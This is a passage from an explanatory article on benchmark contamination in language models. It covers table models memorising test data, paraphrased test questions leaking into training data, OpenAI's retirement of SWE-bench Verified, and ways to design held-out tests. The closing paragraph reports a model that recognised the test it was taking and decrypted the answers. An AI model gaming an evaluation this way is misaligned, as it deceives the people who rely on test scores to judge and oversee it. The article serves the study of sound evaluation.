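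Tabula-8B's median lifts were lower than its averages, at 2.5 points on yes/no tasks and −0.3 on tasks with more classes. On a dataset about strokes, it was right 94.9 percent of the time, exactly as often as a rule that always predicts "no stroke". But Gorla and Puduppully identified the most common class from the test set, while the model saw only four labelled rows, too few to show how rare strokes were. Although a lift near zero means that the model is of little use on such a table, it does not refute the claim that Tabula-8B beats XGBoost when both have only a few rows.

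In the remaining 46 datasets, as in the Bitcoin task, the model must choose which of four ranges a number falls in. Tabula-8B's median lift on these was about 33 points. Gorla and Puduppully suspected that the answer format was part of the difficulty. They trained another version, Alpaca+Q, on the instructions plus 10,000 questions in this format from 20 of the datasets, and compared the models on the other 26. Average lift was 5.6 points for Alpaca, 25.8 for Alpaca+Q and 34.0 for Tabula-8B. Tabula-8B's lead over Alpaca+Q came entirely from the 12 stock and financial datasets, where its lift was 66.1 points and Alpaca+Q's was 48.2. On the other 14, the two models were nearly equal, at 6.5 and 6.7.

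Alpaca+Q gained 48.2 points on financial data without T4, so those tasks are easy. Their inputs include the "adjusted" closing price, which is usually the same as the closing price for recent days. Alpaca+Q also scored 94.2 percent on the Peloton task, so Llama's pretraining and some practice with the format were nearly enough. It is unclear whether the model calculates weekdays or remembers them. Knowing the calendar is not leakage for someone who wants workouts labelled, but the score is still no evidence that the model can reason about tables.

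The dataset names in the full results suggest two further kinds of overlap. Four of the 20 datasets used to train Alpaca+Q are about insurance, and a fifth insurance dataset stayed in the evaluation. Alpaca+Q scored 83.4 percent on it, against 65.9 for Tabula-8B. The five are probably copies of one popular table, in which case the control's training data also overlapped with the test data. Six of the yes/no datasets have "diabetes" in their names, and the most common class makes up the same share of each, 65.1 percent, so the 165 datasets probably amount to fewer independent tests.

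Gorla and Puduppully conclude that memorisation and familiarity with the format explain Tabula-8B's results better than any learned skill with tables. The evidence is strong on the financial data and weaker on the classification tasks. When they left out the five classification datasets with known contamination, Tabula-8B still led Alpaca by 4.1 points on average, down from 4.9. Some of that remaining lead may also come from contamination, since they searched T4 mainly for the best-scoring datasets and could not search all of its millions of files. They also did not retrain the model without the matching rows, so the effect of those rows on its scores is unknown. They tested a single model on about half of its benchmark, and only conjecture that their conclusion extends to other table models.

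### Test questions in other words

Text models have the same problem when training data contain a test question in different words. In an early demonstration, Arena, which runs a popular ranking of chatbots, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded questions from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The model scored 85.9 percent on the original questions. Searches for shared word sequences and for similar embeddings failed to detect the reworded questions.

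A German research consortium accidentally trained a model on paraphrased test questions and reported it in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026). The model, Soofi S, has about 30 billion parameters. The last part of its training data included paraphrased questions from the splits labeled "train" in 25 benchmarks. One of these was GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions that has no training split. The hosting site Hugging Face labels GPQA's single file of questions "train" by default. The program that collected the data selected splits by name, so it paraphrased the test questions in English and German and added them to the training data.

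People outside the project noticed this in the published data shortly after the release. The developers had tracked the model's scores during training and seen nothing unusual. Its score on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of the benchmark, rose from 32.3 to 43.4 without a sudden jump, and scores on other benchmarks rose by similar amounts, such as 9.0 points on one part of MMLU. Some of the 11-point gain may therefore be real improvement.

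Droste and colleagues removed GPQA from their results and found the same mistake with three other benchmarks, which they had not used for evaluation. Before approving each training split, they now check how its creators described it, which would have prevented the mistake. They also search the training data for word sequences that occur in the tests. That search would be a weak defence on its own, because rewording breaks up such sequences.

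In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how common such duplicates are in the published training data of the language model Olmo 3. They searched all of the data from the later training stages and a 1 percent sample of the pretraining data. For each test item, they used embeddings to find the closest training texts, then had a language model judge whether solving the training item would be enough to solve the test item. All the items in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one such duplicate, as did 76 percent of the problems they took from the programming contest site Codeforces. The best standard filter they tried removed 6.5 percent of the duplicates.

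One MBPP task is to flatten a nested list, and the matching training item is another programmer's function that does the same. A coding assistant should have seen such functions, and users will ask for them. The overlap figure for MBPP undermines the claim that it tests new problems, but it does not show that writing these functions is a useless skill.

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested whether training on duplicates of some test items raises scores on the others. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworked versions of half the items in MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles. Accuracy rose from 66.0 percent to 87.5 percent on that half and to 87.9 percent on the other half. It stayed near 28 percent on a control benchmark of detective puzzles, but the model was already close to guessing there before fine-tuning. The two halves of MuSR evidently share enough structure that training on one also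 improves scores on the other. Deleting the duplicated items from a test set and scoring the rest would therefore still give an inflated result.

They then repeated the experiment with a dose meant to be realistic, four duplicates of each item among 10,000 training examples. For Olmo 3 and two Qwen models, accuracy on the other half ended 10 to 11 points higher than with clean training data. More than half of Olmo 3's gap arose because the clean model got worse with further training. The dose was estimated from MBPP because a search of the Olmo data found no MuSR duplicates. The effect varied by benchmark. Reworked duplicates did not help on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Duplicates of MBPP also raised accuracy on a related coding benchmark by 12 points, which looks like a broader improvement.

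### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a bug report and the code as it was before the fix, and hidden tests check its solution. OpenAI published this version in August 2024, and it became the standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

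One reason was faulty tests. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model often failed and found serious faults in at least 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 tasks. Some tests, for example, required a function name that isn't in the bug report. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6 percent, and the best score at the time was 80.9 percent.

The other reason was contamination, since the bug reports, the fixes and the projects' release notes are all public and many developers train on them. To look for this, OpenAI had its GPT-5 model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. Each model reproduced details of the original human fix for at least one task, and Gemini did so when given only the task's identifier.

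The two faults interact because a model that has memorized a project's history can pass a faulty test that an equally good programmer without that memory would fail. In one task, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that the report does not specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that the project had added this parameter and gave about the right version. OpenAI's evidence shows that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but the announcement doesn't estimate how many of the 500 they could recall or how many points this added.

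OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where the same questioning found fewer and milder cases of recall. Five months later it withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks in Pro's public part are broken. Contamination had not disappeared either. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic added footnotes about memorisation to their Pro scores that spring.

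### What each remedy holds out

No test can be new in every respect to a model pretrained on much of the web. Each available remedy makes a different part of the test new.

| Test data | What is new to the model | What may be familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Dated after training | The items and their answers | The source, schema, template and method of solution |
| Private | The items, and often the schema | Public templates and standard software |
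| Known tables with new names or layout | The names and structure | The records |
| Generated by a program | The particular values and answers | The template |
| Public items with no match in an open corpus | Whatever the search can detect | Reworded copies and related items |

Dated tests suit fields that regularly produce new cases. LiveCodeBench sorts programming problems by date, so a developer can score a model only on those published after its training ended. But new cases can closely resemble old ones. Next month's Bitcoin prices will come in the same columns, and the adjusted price will still reveal the answer. A new contest problem may need an algorithm that the model has practised on hundreds of old ones. If the intended use is next month's prices, this familiarity is legitimate, as with a time-based split. A model may score lower on newer items because it hasn't seen them in training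 or because they are harder. Comparing two models whose training ended at different times helps to separate these causes, because exposure should make each model's score drop at its own cut-off date. A dated test also expires, since the next model's training data will include it.

Private tests stay unseen for longer, but outsiders can't check them. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately, as in its GDPval benchmark. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI reported 73.1 percent for GPT-5.5 on an internal coding benchmark without describing its contents or how they were vetted. Reviewers found the faults in SWE-bench Verified and Pro because they could read the tasks. Using a private test also makes it less private, because testing a model through a company's online service sends the questions to that company.

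A firm with its own unpublished documents can hold out data more easily than a benchmark's creators can. The invoice firm's files have probably never been on the web, so holding out eight suppliers still works for their invoices. The model may have learned about the billing software from its public manual, but that will help it just as much when the next supplier uses the same product.

Altering a public test, as EvoSchema and SGD-X do for schemas, takes less work than writing a new one, but a model may still recall the records when only the names change. In the file that Gorla and Puduppully found, the data on women's work already had different column names from the test, and Tabula-8B still scored 99.6 percent. To prevent recall, the values have to change too, along with any answers that depend on them. Gorla and Puduppully cite Bordt and colleagues (2024), who found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4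 had memorised many popular tables word for word and that accuracy fell by 6 points when the data were perturbed.

A program that generates new tasks can easily change every value, but all its tasks share the program's templates. The MuSR experiment shows that once examples are public and other developers train on something similar, the score on new puzzles can rise by 20 points without a matching rise elsewhere. Synthetic tests are therefore most useful for narrow questions, such as whether a model can name the weekday for dates so far in the future that few web tables contain them. They are poor evidence about performance on real documents, which vary in ways the program's author did not think of.

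Running the fingerprint and neighbour searches of an ordinary overlap audit on an open corpus shows the developer which test items to remove or score separately, but doesn't itself hold anything out. Spiesberger and colleagues needed two days on eight graphics processors to embed 260 gigabytes of text, which included only 1 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining data. For most leading models, outsiders can't do even this, because the companies don't publish their corpora. The search of T4 was also incomplete, because it covered the tables that Tabula-8B trained on but not the text that Llama 3 trained on. Before any fine-tuning, Llama already named the right type for 67.7 percent of the Pokémon in another of the ten datasets, where always naming the most common type would score 14 percent.

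A control score is useful with any of these tests. Spiesberger and colleagues advise also reporting the model's score on a second benchmark from the same field, one on which it does clearly better than guessing. If a new model improves on the main benchmark but not on this control, the gain is probably specific to the main benchmark. Gorla and Puduppully likewise ask for a comparison with a model that had general instruction training but no practice on the task.

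All of this assumes that the model works from memory. A model that can search the web during a test may find the answers there, even if its developers filtered the training data carefully. On GPQA and two other question sets, Scale Labs found that search agents came across the published questions and answers about 3 percent of the time. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the test it was taking and decrypted the answers. A valid test of a search agent also has to block or log access to pages that contain the test.
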